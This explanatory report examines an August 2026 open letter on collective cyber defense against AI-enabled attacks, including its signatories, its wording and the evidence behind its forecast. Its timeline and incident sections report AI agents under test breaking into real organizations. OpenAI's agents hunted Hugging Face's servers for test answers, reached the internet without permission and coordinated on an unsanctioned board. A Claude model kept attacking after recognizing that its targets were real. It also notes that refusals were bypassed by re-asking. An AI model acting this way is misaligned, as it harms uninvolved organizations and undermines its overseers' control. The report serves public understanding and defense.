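# The August 2026 open letter on collective defense against AI-enabled cyberattacks

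## What the letter says and what led to it

OpenAI published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on its website on 27 August 2026. More than 100 organizations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The signatories predict that attackers will soon use AI to break into computer systems far more often and with more skill, and they want defenders to use AI to repair those systems first. Most of the letter lists tasks for four groups: every organization, security and technology companies, governments, and the developers of the most capable AI models.

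### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way its owner has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't allow, such as reading a private database. A patch is new code, usually from the software's maker, that removes the flaw. It protects only those who install it, so a hospital that waits a year to do so stays open to attack during that time.

An agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems over many steps with little human direction. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. In June 2026 testimony posted on the website of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) reported that the best agents can now find previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own. Meserole saw this as the continuation of a long trend, not a sudden jump.

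Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier AI companies develop them. These companies usually keep the models on their own servers, where they can monitor customers and refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). This is why the signatories speak of a "defenders' window", a period when defenders have stronger AI than most attackers. That advantage shrinks as similar models become widely available. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since released open-weight models with such capabilities.

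Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as water, power, hospitals and the networks that carry internet traffic.

### The text from beginning to end

The letter opens with "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months" because models around the world are getting more capable. They cite no figures or studies for this forecast and do not say how many attacks would count as "far more widespread." They also see reason for hope, because AI already helps defenders repair faults that have piled up over years.

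The letter then sets out three principles. The first is that present security practice will not be enough. The faults it lists are old: unpatched software, weak authentication, accounts with more permissions than they need, and "technical debt", the outdated code that organizations keep running because replacing it costs money. Attackers already exploit such faults without AI, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) pointed out. Fixing them would be sensible even if the forecast turned out to be wrong, which makes this the easiest part of the letter to defend.

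Under the second principle, the signatories propose giving more defenders cyber-capable AI, meaning models that can find, exploit or fix real security weaknesses. Their reasoning is mostly economic. A small water utility cannot afford to hire a specialist, but it may be able to afford a model that does part of the specialist's work. And once one organization has a verified fix, meaning one tested after installation and found to close the weakness, others can copy it.

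The principle of a collective response contains probably the most debatable sentence in the letter. The signatories write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive: no single company should control the future." A few lines earlier, they describe the same advance as the source of the danger. Both could be true if defenders adopt new models faster than attackers do, but the signatories give no argument that defenders will. They also do not ask any developer to slow down.

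The letter then lists tasks in four numbered paragraphs. Every organization should treat cyber defense as an emergency, second only to critical business operations. It should fix its worst weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and hold AI-generated code to a higher standard. If installing a patch would interrupt an essential service, the organization should use compensating controls, which are protections around the weakness, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet. Security and technology companies should keep testing defenses against the strongest AI, help infrastructure operators install AI tools, and share what they learn about attackers.

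The letter asks governments to coordinate from the local to the international level, fund essential services that lack staff or budget, and speed up the growth of trusted access programs, through which AI companies give vetted defenders models or abilities that they withhold from the public. The last item on the governments' list is "Impose costs on attackers," but the letter doesn't say whether that means sanctions, prosecutions or counterattacks. It asks frontier AI companies to provide model access, funding, training and practical help, and to make sure that people can trace what an agent did and hold someone accountable for it. It also asks them to invest in testing and in private disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a vulnerability before making it public.

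The letter closes with an appeal to leaders in industry and government to put their technology, resources and expertise into the effort, starting with the teams that protect essential services.

### Missing commitments

The signatories set no deadlines, don't specify how much "significant funding" AI companies should provide, and don't assign any task to a particular signatory. The closest thing to a target is their request that security companies measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are reasonable measures, but the signatories give no starting figure or goal for any of them. Writing for Axios the day the letter was published, Sabin (2026) noted in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories had made no commitments and promised no specific investments.

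Signing the letter does not create a duty either. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, published on the website The Next Web, Constantin (2026) compared the letter with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. From 11 September 2026, the Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting within 24 hours. Constantin argued that the Act makes mandatory much of what the letter requests. This is true of repairing and reporting flaws in products, but the Act does not cover the parts of the letter about money, training and access to models.

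### Two accounts of one request

First-day reports differ on what the signatories asked of frontier AI companies. Sabin's Axios article, published at 17:00 UTC, said they asked the companies to open their most capable "response models" to defenders during major cyber incidents. That evening, SiliconANGLE reported that AI developers had the longest list of tasks, including "support during live incidents". A New York Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times, said the signatories asked AI labs to provide their "best" models to hospitals and infrastructure providers.

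The copy of OpenAI's page stored on the same day contains none of this. It has only the phrase "responsible model access" and doesn't mention major incidents. Its paragraph for frontier AI companies is the shortest of the four, at 64 words compared with 91 to 102 for the others. The page had the same wording on 29 August, apart from an added invitation for other organizations to join, subject to approval.

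OpenAI did not change the request between those two copies. It is unclear whether it did so earlier, either before or shortly after publication. Axios published its article eighteen seconds after the hour, which suggests that Sabin had an advance text, and "response models" is an odd phrase for a reporter to make up. But Sabin put quotation marks around the words about funding and training, which match the stored text, and none around the words about major incidents. SiliconANGLE's article is weak corroboration because it cites Axios on another point and may have taken this one from Axios too. Its remark about the longest list could also be true of the stored text if the reader counted separate items instead of words.

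Other reports did not mention incidents. Constantin, writing about an hour after Sabin, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) both summarized the request as access, money and training. A day later, TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* quoted the phrase "responsible model access". The most likely explanation seems to be an advance draft with a more specific request, but nobody can confirm this without a copy.

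If companies had to open their strongest models to defenders during a major incident, an outsider could check after the next large breach whether a company had complied. The wording "responsible model access" lets the company decide which model to provide, to whom and when.

### The months before the letter

- April 2026: OpenAI publishes a cybersecurity plan in five parts. The first two, wider access to defensive AI and coordination between government and industry, return in the letter.
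- June: The "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that AI will transform cyber operations within months, a statement that Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, recalled when the letter came out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announces that an autonomous agent system has broken into part of its infrastructure. It does not yet know which model drove the attack.
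- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) discloses that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they went looking in Hugging Face's systems for the solutions to the test.
- 30 July: Anthropic reports that its Claude models, also under test, have entered the systems of three real organizations.
- 18 August: Three US agencies warn that attackers are using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on industrial controllers of a kind found in water utilities and factories.
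- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its full report on the Hugging Face incident.
- 27 August: The letter appears.

The 26 August report was more critical of OpenAI than the July statement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In July, the agents entered Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

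In its summary of *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including openly available ones, would soon reach comparable abilities. The letter made a similar forecast a day later, but OpenAI's was supported by a real case. The incident shows that an AI system can carry out a long intrusion against a real company, but not how soon criminals will be able to do the same, since the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

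Anthropic's three cases resemble OpenAI's less than some coverage suggested. Crellin wrote that a Claude model "broke out" of its testing environment, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a different account. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into real systems, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, the machines had an open internet connection, while Claude had been told in its instructions that they had none. Claude then treated real targets as part of the exercise.

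Anthropic concluded that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in training the model to act as its developers intend. The company has an interest in that reading, and its evidence only partly supports it. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognized that the target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it recognized the same thing. Perhaps more worrying for defenders, the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, even though the model had used only basic techniques.

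The signatories mention none of these events. The tasks for frontier AI companies do not include containing their own experiments, unless the lines on traceable agents and continuous monitoring count. The New York Times took the letter as a sign of fear about AI's hacking abilities and about whether the labs can control their models. The text supports the first part of that reading, but the worry about control seems to come from the letter's timing. OpenAI had already made similar proposals in its April plan, months before the breach.

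The request for model access has a clearer link to the July incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's investigators tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program only after the attack. A rule that opened the strongest models to defenders during major incidents, as in Sabin's version of the letter, would have covered this case, but it is unclear whether "responsible model access" would have.

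## Who signed, who did not, and what a signature shows

### Joining the list

OpenAI gathered the first signatures before it published the letter. At least one signatory, the security company SpecterOps, had a statement ready on 27 August explaining why it was taking part (Frank, 2026, *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*). It is unclear how OpenAI chose the organizations it approached.

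By 29 August, OpenAI had added an invitation for others to sign, under which later signatories would be listed by name without a logo. This suggests that the first signatories were listed with logos. OpenAI's page gave no criteria for approval, so outsiders can't tell what the company checked or whether it turned anyone away.

The list of signatories grew by roughly 30 percent in a week. OODA Loop's *'We have a limited window'* put the number at 116 on the first day. On 28 August, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reported over 120. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130, and Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reported more than 130. By 3 September, according to the news site TechInformed, OpenAI and more than 150 other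 organizations had signed.

The latest full copy of OpenAI's list has 128 names. Judging by its length, the copy dates from the last days of August, so at least 20 organizations probably joined later. A company missing from the copy could be one of them.

### The signatories by trade

flyingpenguin, the blog of a security consultancy, published a detailed breakdown of the first-day list. Davi Ottenheimer almost certainly wrote the post. The blog's *About* page names Ottenheimer as the consultancy's president, and the blog has an archive called *All posts by Davi Ottenheimer*. The post is a polemic whose author thinks OpenAI could hardly have published a dumber letter, but it has two useful tables of signatories, one by country and one by sector.

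Ottenheimer could not verify eight of the 116 names and sorted the other 108 by country. Eleven of these are missing from the sector table, among them Dell and the data center operator Equinix. With those 11 added, and with each company in one group only, the 108 signatories divide as follows:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 38 | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta, Trail of Bits |
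| Banks, payment firms, insurers and other finance | 20 | Citi, Capital One, Visa, Mastercard, Zurich |
| Business software and developer tools | 14 | SAP, Adobe, Red Hat, Hugging Face |
| Consultancies and IT service firms | 8 | Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG, PwC |
| AI developers and large cloud providers | 7 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Telecoms and internet infrastructure | 6 | Deutsche Telekom, Lumen, Cloudflare, Akamai |
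| Chips and hardware | 5 | AMD, Arm, Dell |
| Others | 10 | General Motors, Shopify, Center for Internet Security |

Security companies are the largest group of signatories, at about a third. Flyingpenguin describes the signatories as the people who sell what the letter recommends, "plus a few of their customers." The phrase "a few of their customers" is unfair to the 20 financial firms that signed. Three are investment funds, which may own shares in the sellers, but the other 17 mostly buy security products. A bank earns little when a hospital buys better defenses, so its signature is probably better evidence of real concern than a vendor's.

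Some signatories are related, so the list reflects fewer independent decisions than it has names. Red Hat belongs to IBM, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman belongs to the insurance broker Marsh. All four signed. The investment firm Thoma Bravo did not sign, but it owns three of the security companies that did (Darktrace, Sophos and Proofpoint). *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) mentions think tanks among the signatories, but none of the 108 is a think tank in the usual sense. Either Axios meant the Center for Internet Security, or the think tanks are among the eight names that Ottenheimer couldn't verify.

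The letter calls for a "global response", but 87 of its 108 signatories (about 80 percent) are from the United States, by Ottenheimer's count on flyingpenguin. Six are from the United Kingdom, six from the European Union and four from Israel. None are from China, India, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil or any country in Africa. These figures depend somewhat on how one assigns multinationals to countries. Ottenheimer counts KPMG as American and PwC as British, for example, although both are networks of national firms.

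The 128-name copy is slightly more international. Unlike the list of 108, it includes the Spanish bank BBVA, the Indian IT company HCLTech and Japan's NTT DATA. They may have joined after the first day or been among the eight unverified names. But it also includes two more American companies, Uber and Scale AI. Even if every other new name were foreign, about 70 percent of the signatories would still be American.

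### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the Center for Internet Security

Hugging Face has the most obvious reason to keep its distance from OpenAI, whose models broke into its servers in July. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack, TechInformed reported. Hugging Face's name was on OpenAI's letter the day after the assessment came out.

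During the breach, commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, so the company had its own reason to support wider access for defenders, and its signature does not show forgiveness. The signature is still more informative than most, because the company had already experienced the kind of attack that the letter predicts.

Anthropic's signature is informative for a similar reason. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) calls the company OpenAI's "archrival". Companies don't usually support a rival's campaign, so Anthropic's signature makes it harder to dismiss the letter as one company's publicity. Anthropic may still have its own interest in signing, because the letter also asks governments to speed up trusted access programs, and Anthropic runs one.

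The Center for Internet Security is the only nonprofit that flyingpenguin could verify on the list. It runs an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which American state and local governments warn each other about attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended its funding agreement with the ISAC on 30 September 2025. Ottenheimer concludes that the letter's request to fund essential services is the center's "own budget request."

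The center has a financial interest in the request, but it is also the signatory closest to the town halls and public utilities that the letter describes as short of staff and money. Because it works with them every day, it would want more money for them even if it didn't need the money itself, so its interest doesn't tell us much about whether the request is justified.

Several other signatories have been attacked themselves. flyingpenguin lists F5, which disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed hackers had taken source code from its development systems, and TransUnion, which reported a breach affecting 4.4 million people in August 2025. Capital One paid an $80 million penalty over a 2019 breach of 106 million records. Ottenheimer complains that the letter makes a forecast about attacks, yet none of these companies contributed data to it. This seems fair. They could have explained how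 their attackers got in and whether AI would have made it easier, which would have been more useful than another signature.

### The missing hospitals and utilities

flyingpenguin's main finding is about who did not sign. The first-day list had no hospital, no water or energy utility and no government agency. It also had no company that specializes in securing operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Dragos, Claroty and Nozomi are among the missing OT specialists. So the letter speaks about water plants and hospitals without a signature from either, and without one from the specialists who protect their machines.

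The absence of a signature means more for some groups than for others. We can infer almost nothing from the absence of governments, because the letter is partly a list of requests to them, and an agency would rarely sign a company's petition addressed to it.

The absence of small utilities is harder to interpret, because a water utility with a handful of employees has nobody whose job includes reading open letters. The signatories' whole complaint is that such places lack staff. But a lack of staff doesn't explain the absence of the large operators on Ottenheimer's list, such as the French water company Veolia, Duke Energy or the hospital chain HCA, which have security departments and lawyers. Either OpenAI did not approach them or they did not want to sign, and in both cases the letter went without the people who could have said whether its advice works inside a plant.

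The absence of OT specialists is probably the most puzzling, because they are commercial security firms and 38 other security firms signed. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, suggested a possible reason in comments to SiliconANGLE. Viakoo secures OT and connected devices and is not among the 108 classified signatories. Gallagher accepted the letter's technical premise but not its optimism, arguing that repairs in industrial systems are too slow for defenders to use their head start. Other OT firms may have found the letter unrealistic for the same reason, but this is a guess based on one person's remarks, and Gallagher did not say whether OpenAI had invited Viakoo.

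### Errors in the tally

Lumen and Deutsche Telekom both signed the letter. Lumen runs one of the world's largest internet backbone networks, which carry traffic over long distances between providers. Ottenheimer is therefore wrong to write on flyingpenguin that none of the three sectors the letter names as victims, including backbone operators, signed it. The post's own sector table lists both companies as signatories, in a row labeled "infrastructure that powers the internet". The German broadcaster DW also reported Deutsche Telekom's signature.

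A second row with the same label lists Cloudflare and Akamai, whose servers deliver a large share of the world's websites. Equinix, which runs data centers where many networks connect to each other, appears only in the country table. At least five internet infrastructure companies therefore signed, so the finding of zero holds for only two of the three sectors, hospitals and water.

Ottenheimer also exaggerates how much of the security industry signed, writing that vendors joined "nearly to a company". The post's own row for established security firms lists 14 signatories and seven absentees. One of the seven, Wiz, belongs to Google, which signed. The post also lists GitHub as absent, although its owner, Microsoft, signed. National Australia Bank, which the post counts as a signatory, is not on the 128-name copy of the list. The bank may have withdrawn, or the entry may have been a mistake.

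A more basic problem is that Ottenheimer picked the absentees by hand. Any list of 116 organizations leaves out nearly every company in the world, so some famous ones will always be missing. The gaps in water and health are convincing because no organization from either sector signed. Ford's absence, for example, means much less because General Motors signed.

Ottenheimer also appears to have an interest that the post does not disclose. The post includes Wirken in its list of absent AI security products and ends by recommending it to water utilities. Wirken is open-source software that sits between an organization's agents and the AI models they use. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its homepage is on a domain called ottenheimer.app. Ottenheimer therefore appears to be promoting a family project, or possibly a personal one, while accusing the signatories of promoting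 theirs. The *About* page also describes Ottenheimer as an adviser to Accenture, a signatory, which would, if anything, be a reason to criticize the letter less. None of this affects the counts, which anyone can check against the names.

### What absence can mean

The best-known absentees in the post are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Apple, Nvidia, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects. None of the seven is on the 128-name copy of the list either. The absence of Meta, xAI and Mistral matters most for an appeal to frontier AI companies, because all three develop large models and the letter's requests to AI companies would apply to them.

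flyingpenguin treats some of these absences as refusals. It says that Apple, Nvidia, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation "declined to endorse the letter", and that Merck, FedEx and Maersk, which suffered huge losses from the NotPetya malware in 2017, "said no". The post gives no evidence that any of them received an invitation. Earlier in the same post, Ottenheimer admits that the missing organizations may never have been asked.

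An organization's name could be missing for at least three reasons: it refused, OpenAI never invited it, or it took too long to decide. The third is quite plausible for a large bank, where lawyers and press officers would have to approve a public statement. That explanation becomes less plausible with time, since a company still missing in September had at least had the chance to apply.

Apple, Nvidia, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation, four of the seven, are unlikely to have left the letter unsigned because they dislike trusted access programs. They already have access to a restricted Anthropic model through such a program, so they would have little reason to object to the idea in general.

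Some companies that did not sign the letter spoke publicly about AI and cyber defense, most clearly Nvidia. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, it announced a group that develops and shares open tools for defenders. The founding partners include Mistral, the Linux Foundation and SpaceXAI, the developer of xAI's Grok models. Siemens, whose industrial controllers were the target of the attacks that US agencies described in August, is also a partner.

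The alliance's argument differs from the letter's in emphasis. NVIDIA cites the Hugging Face investigation to argue that defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own machines, and it warns governments against blanket restrictions on open models. OpenAI's letter does not mention open-weight models and calls for wider access through trusted access programs. A company that sees dependence on a few closed providers as part of the problem might well hesitate to sign such a letter.

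But this can't be the whole explanation, because more than 30 of the alliance's partners also signed the letter, including Hugging Face, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM. NVIDIA itself writes that the world needs both open and closed models. Readers can infer little from a missing name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the alliance's founding partners, and by Ottenheimer's reasoning they would have "declined" to support open security tools.

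Meta, Apple and JPMorgan are on neither list, so we lack even this indirect evidence for them. The AI security firm Noma Security is also on flyingpenguin's absent list, but its chief information security officer, Diana Kelley, commented on the letter. She told SiliconANGLE that AI was changing the economics of attack faster than most organizations were fixing old weaknesses, which is similar to the letter's argument. Kelley didn't explain why Noma had not signed, but her comment shows that a company can agree with the letter's argument without signing it.

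### Reasons for signing

The letter's text binds nobody, so the word "pledge" in SecurityWeek's headline is too strong for nearly all signatories. OpenAI is the exception because it announced some commitments of its own alongside the letter.

The signatories that explained why they signed mostly said that they agreed with the letter and had been acting on its principles for years. Frank wrote that SpecterOps supported all three principles and that, in its experience, defenders improve when they can study an attacker's methods, reproduce them and watch how they spread through a network. 1Password, which makes a password manager, linked its support to its existing products. According to TechInformed, it pointed to integrations that let AI agents log in to systems without seeing the passwords.

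In a longer statement by John Peterson, the security company Sophos called its signature "an outward expression of the work we have pursued for years." As an example, it cited a collection of 20 million files that it released with the company ReversingLabs in 2020 so that researchers could test malware detection methods. It also argued that a powerful model does little good if only a few specialized organizations can use it safely. Sophos has more than 625,000 customers, many of them small, and sees itself as the channel for getting such models to them.

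Unlike most signatories, Sophos described signing as a commitment. It promised to share research responsibly, bring advanced AI to organizations without specialists, and keep people accountable for important decisions. It proposed to measure progress by whether weaknesses get fixed and attacks get stopped. But it set no dates or amounts, and much of its statement describes its existing products and its membership in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for defenders. Such a signature shows that a company's existing business fits the letter, but it is weak evidence that the company will do anything new.

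Peterson's statement also says that the letter asks organizations to expand automation carefully while keeping people responsible for consequential decisions, but neither the 27 August copy nor the 29 August copy contains such a passage. The closest line is addressed to AI companies and asks them to make sure that agents are traceable and accountable.

Peterson may have paraphrased too freely, or may have been describing an earlier draft, as Sabin of Axios may have been. Because both described passages that are missing from the published letter, it is somewhat more likely that the text changed than if only one had. If OpenAI revised the text after showing it to signatories, some of them may have agreed to wording that the public never saw, and their signatures would be better evidence of support for the general idea than for any particular sentence.

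## Testing the warning about "the coming months"

### Two forecasts about months

The letter's signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become more common and more skillful "in the coming months". Readers can easily confuse this forecast with an earlier warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

Senior officials from six agencies signed that warning, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) posted on 22 June 2026. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the officials predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and the sentence about months follows that prediction. The months are therefore the time until models have those capabilities, and the officials don't forecast how many attacks there will be. Their prediction could come true without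 any extra attacks, for example if defenders got the new models first or criminals kept using methods that already worked.

CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interprets the statement in a third way, as a warning that models with advanced hacking abilities would be available to the general public within the year. The statement doesn't mention public release, but that is a reasonable guess at what worried the officials. CyberScoop also noted that the officials cited no classified sources, so outsiders have to judge the statement on public evidence.

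The letter's claim requires more to happen than the other two do. Capable models must exist, attackers must get hold of them, and those attackers must then attack more than they did before.

### Brockman's argument

The letter gives no argument for its forecast, but OpenAI's president had published one ten days earlier, on 17 August. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman reasoned roughly as follows:

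1. Frontier models can already carry out parts of real attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login details.
2. Open-weight models with such skills appear "only a few months behind the frontier". Brockman expected the next one at the end of August.
3. Attackers adopt these models.
4. Weaknesses that organizations have ignored for years, such as forgotten permissions, become easy to find and exploit.

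Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find the same weaknesses, so it matters who starts first. The defenders' window is the time between when they start and when attackers do.

Brockman described a small experiment to show how easy it has become to find weaknesses. A publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes, then spent about an hour fixing them. This is weak evidence about attacks, because Brockman says many of the issues probably weren't exploitable on their own, and the model could change the site's settings through its owner's browser, which an attacker's model could not. The experiment does show that a site owner can now get a security check with almost no effort.

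The essay's claim about attackers is its least supported. Brockman says the Hugging Face incident previews what "a typical threat actor" will be able to do in the coming months. This is a bolder claim than any in the letter, since the agents in that incident ran mainly on an internal prototype. The prediction would come true only if ordinary criminals could soon deploy agents that find unknown flaws and combine them without expert help.

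### Skills at the frontier

The first step is the easiest to confirm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the earlier rate.

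Two models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the earlier GPT-5.4.

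Progress continued after the letter. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their risk because two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test contained no planted flaw. This makes it more realistic than most tests, in which the designer hides a weakness and the model only has to find it.

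### The lag of open-weight models

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models to find which closed model each one matched. The lag is the time between the release dates of the open-weight model and the closed model it matched.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that would need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded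 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

This broadly supports Brockman's "few months", but the apparent narrowing is less certain because it depends on two models, and the old and new ranges overlap. On the simulated network, V4-Pro scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier of cyber skills. V4-Pro's lag in long attacks must therefore have been more than seven months. The simulated networks had no defenders, so none of these models had to avoid getting caught. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

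If the same lag applied to the two closed models from April, equally capable open-weight models would arrive between August and November 2026, almost exactly when the signatories expected attacks to rise. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks about 55 percent as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 percent as long. This gap may not help defenders much, because an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit a flaw that has had a patch for years.

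A model's price may matter more than its skill. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro on 1,000 networks for about $1,200. Most of those attempts might fail, but the attacker needs only a few to succeed. V4-Pro's safeguards would hardly hinder the attacker, since AISI's testers got past its occasional refusals by asking again.

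The window may also be shorter than the lag, because some attackers steal access to closed models instead of waiting for open-weight ones. In May, an intruder took over an account at a cloud provider, filled in the form that unlocks the provider's AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

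### Fast exploitation and slow growth in intrusions

CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, published some of the best attack data available in August. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) contains two figures that seem hard to reconcile. For vulnerabilities with a public proof of concept (sample code that demonstrates how to exploit them), 88 percent of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw between January and June took place within 48 hours of the code's release. But intrusions overall rose by only about 4 percent in the year to June, after rising by 27 percent the year before.

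SiliconANGLE's article on the letter made the first figure sound worse than it is by saying that attackers had picked up 88 percent of newly public exploits within 48 hours. CrowdStrike counted only exploitation that it observed, which leaves out proofs of concept that nobody used. If researchers published 1,000 proofs of concept and attackers used 50 of them, 44 within two days, the figure would be 88 percent even though 950 were never used.

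The 88 percent figure measures speed and the 4 percent figure measures volume, so one can change without the other. An organization that takes a month to install a patch is exposed whether an attacker arrives on day two or day 20. Arriving earlier adds victims only among organizations that would have installed the patch between those days.

The figures can both be true for two other reasons. First, attackers can get in without exploiting software flaws. CrowdStrike saw twice as many intrusions through voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access, in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Second, the 88 percent covers six months while the 4 percent covers twelve, so the annual total could partly hide a late rise in exploitation.

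The comparison between 4 and 27 percent is unreliable in any case, because earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while this one includes automated attacks. It is unclear whether CrowdStrike recounted the previous year to include them. If it did not, intrusions by a person typing commands may have declined, with automated attacks making up the difference. If it did, 4 percent is a fair figure for the past year but is not comparable with the earlier 27 percent.

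CrowdStrike calls the plateau "expected" and says that attackers are putting more time into complex campaigns. This may be right, but almost any result would fit such an explanation. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, and if intrusions had jumped, it could have said that the threat was growing instead of maturing.

Neither figure measures how much of the work AI did. CrowdStrike believes AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but a skilled attacker can adapt published code in a day without AI.

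Its best-known figure on AI has a different problem, which is that CrowdStrike describes it in two ways. In the press release for its *2026 Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged by 89 percent in 2025, and later that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89 percent. These could be very different measures. The second might include every attack by a gang that writes its phishing emails with a chatbot, even attacks in which AI played no part.

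CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many of its detection leads as people do. A lead is only a signal that an analyst should check, so this figure is not a count of attacks. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) describes the activity as risky behavior on company computers, which could include an employee's own coding agent doing something unusual.

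### September to early December

The NCSC's annual review is a useful starting point because it covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended four days after the letter. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deceiving staff.

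When the review came out on 3 November, the predicted rise was still hard to see. Officials said software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, including more than a thousand in one month in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. One would expect this either early in a defender's window, when the people repairing software have better models than the people attacking it, or if the danger were exaggerated.

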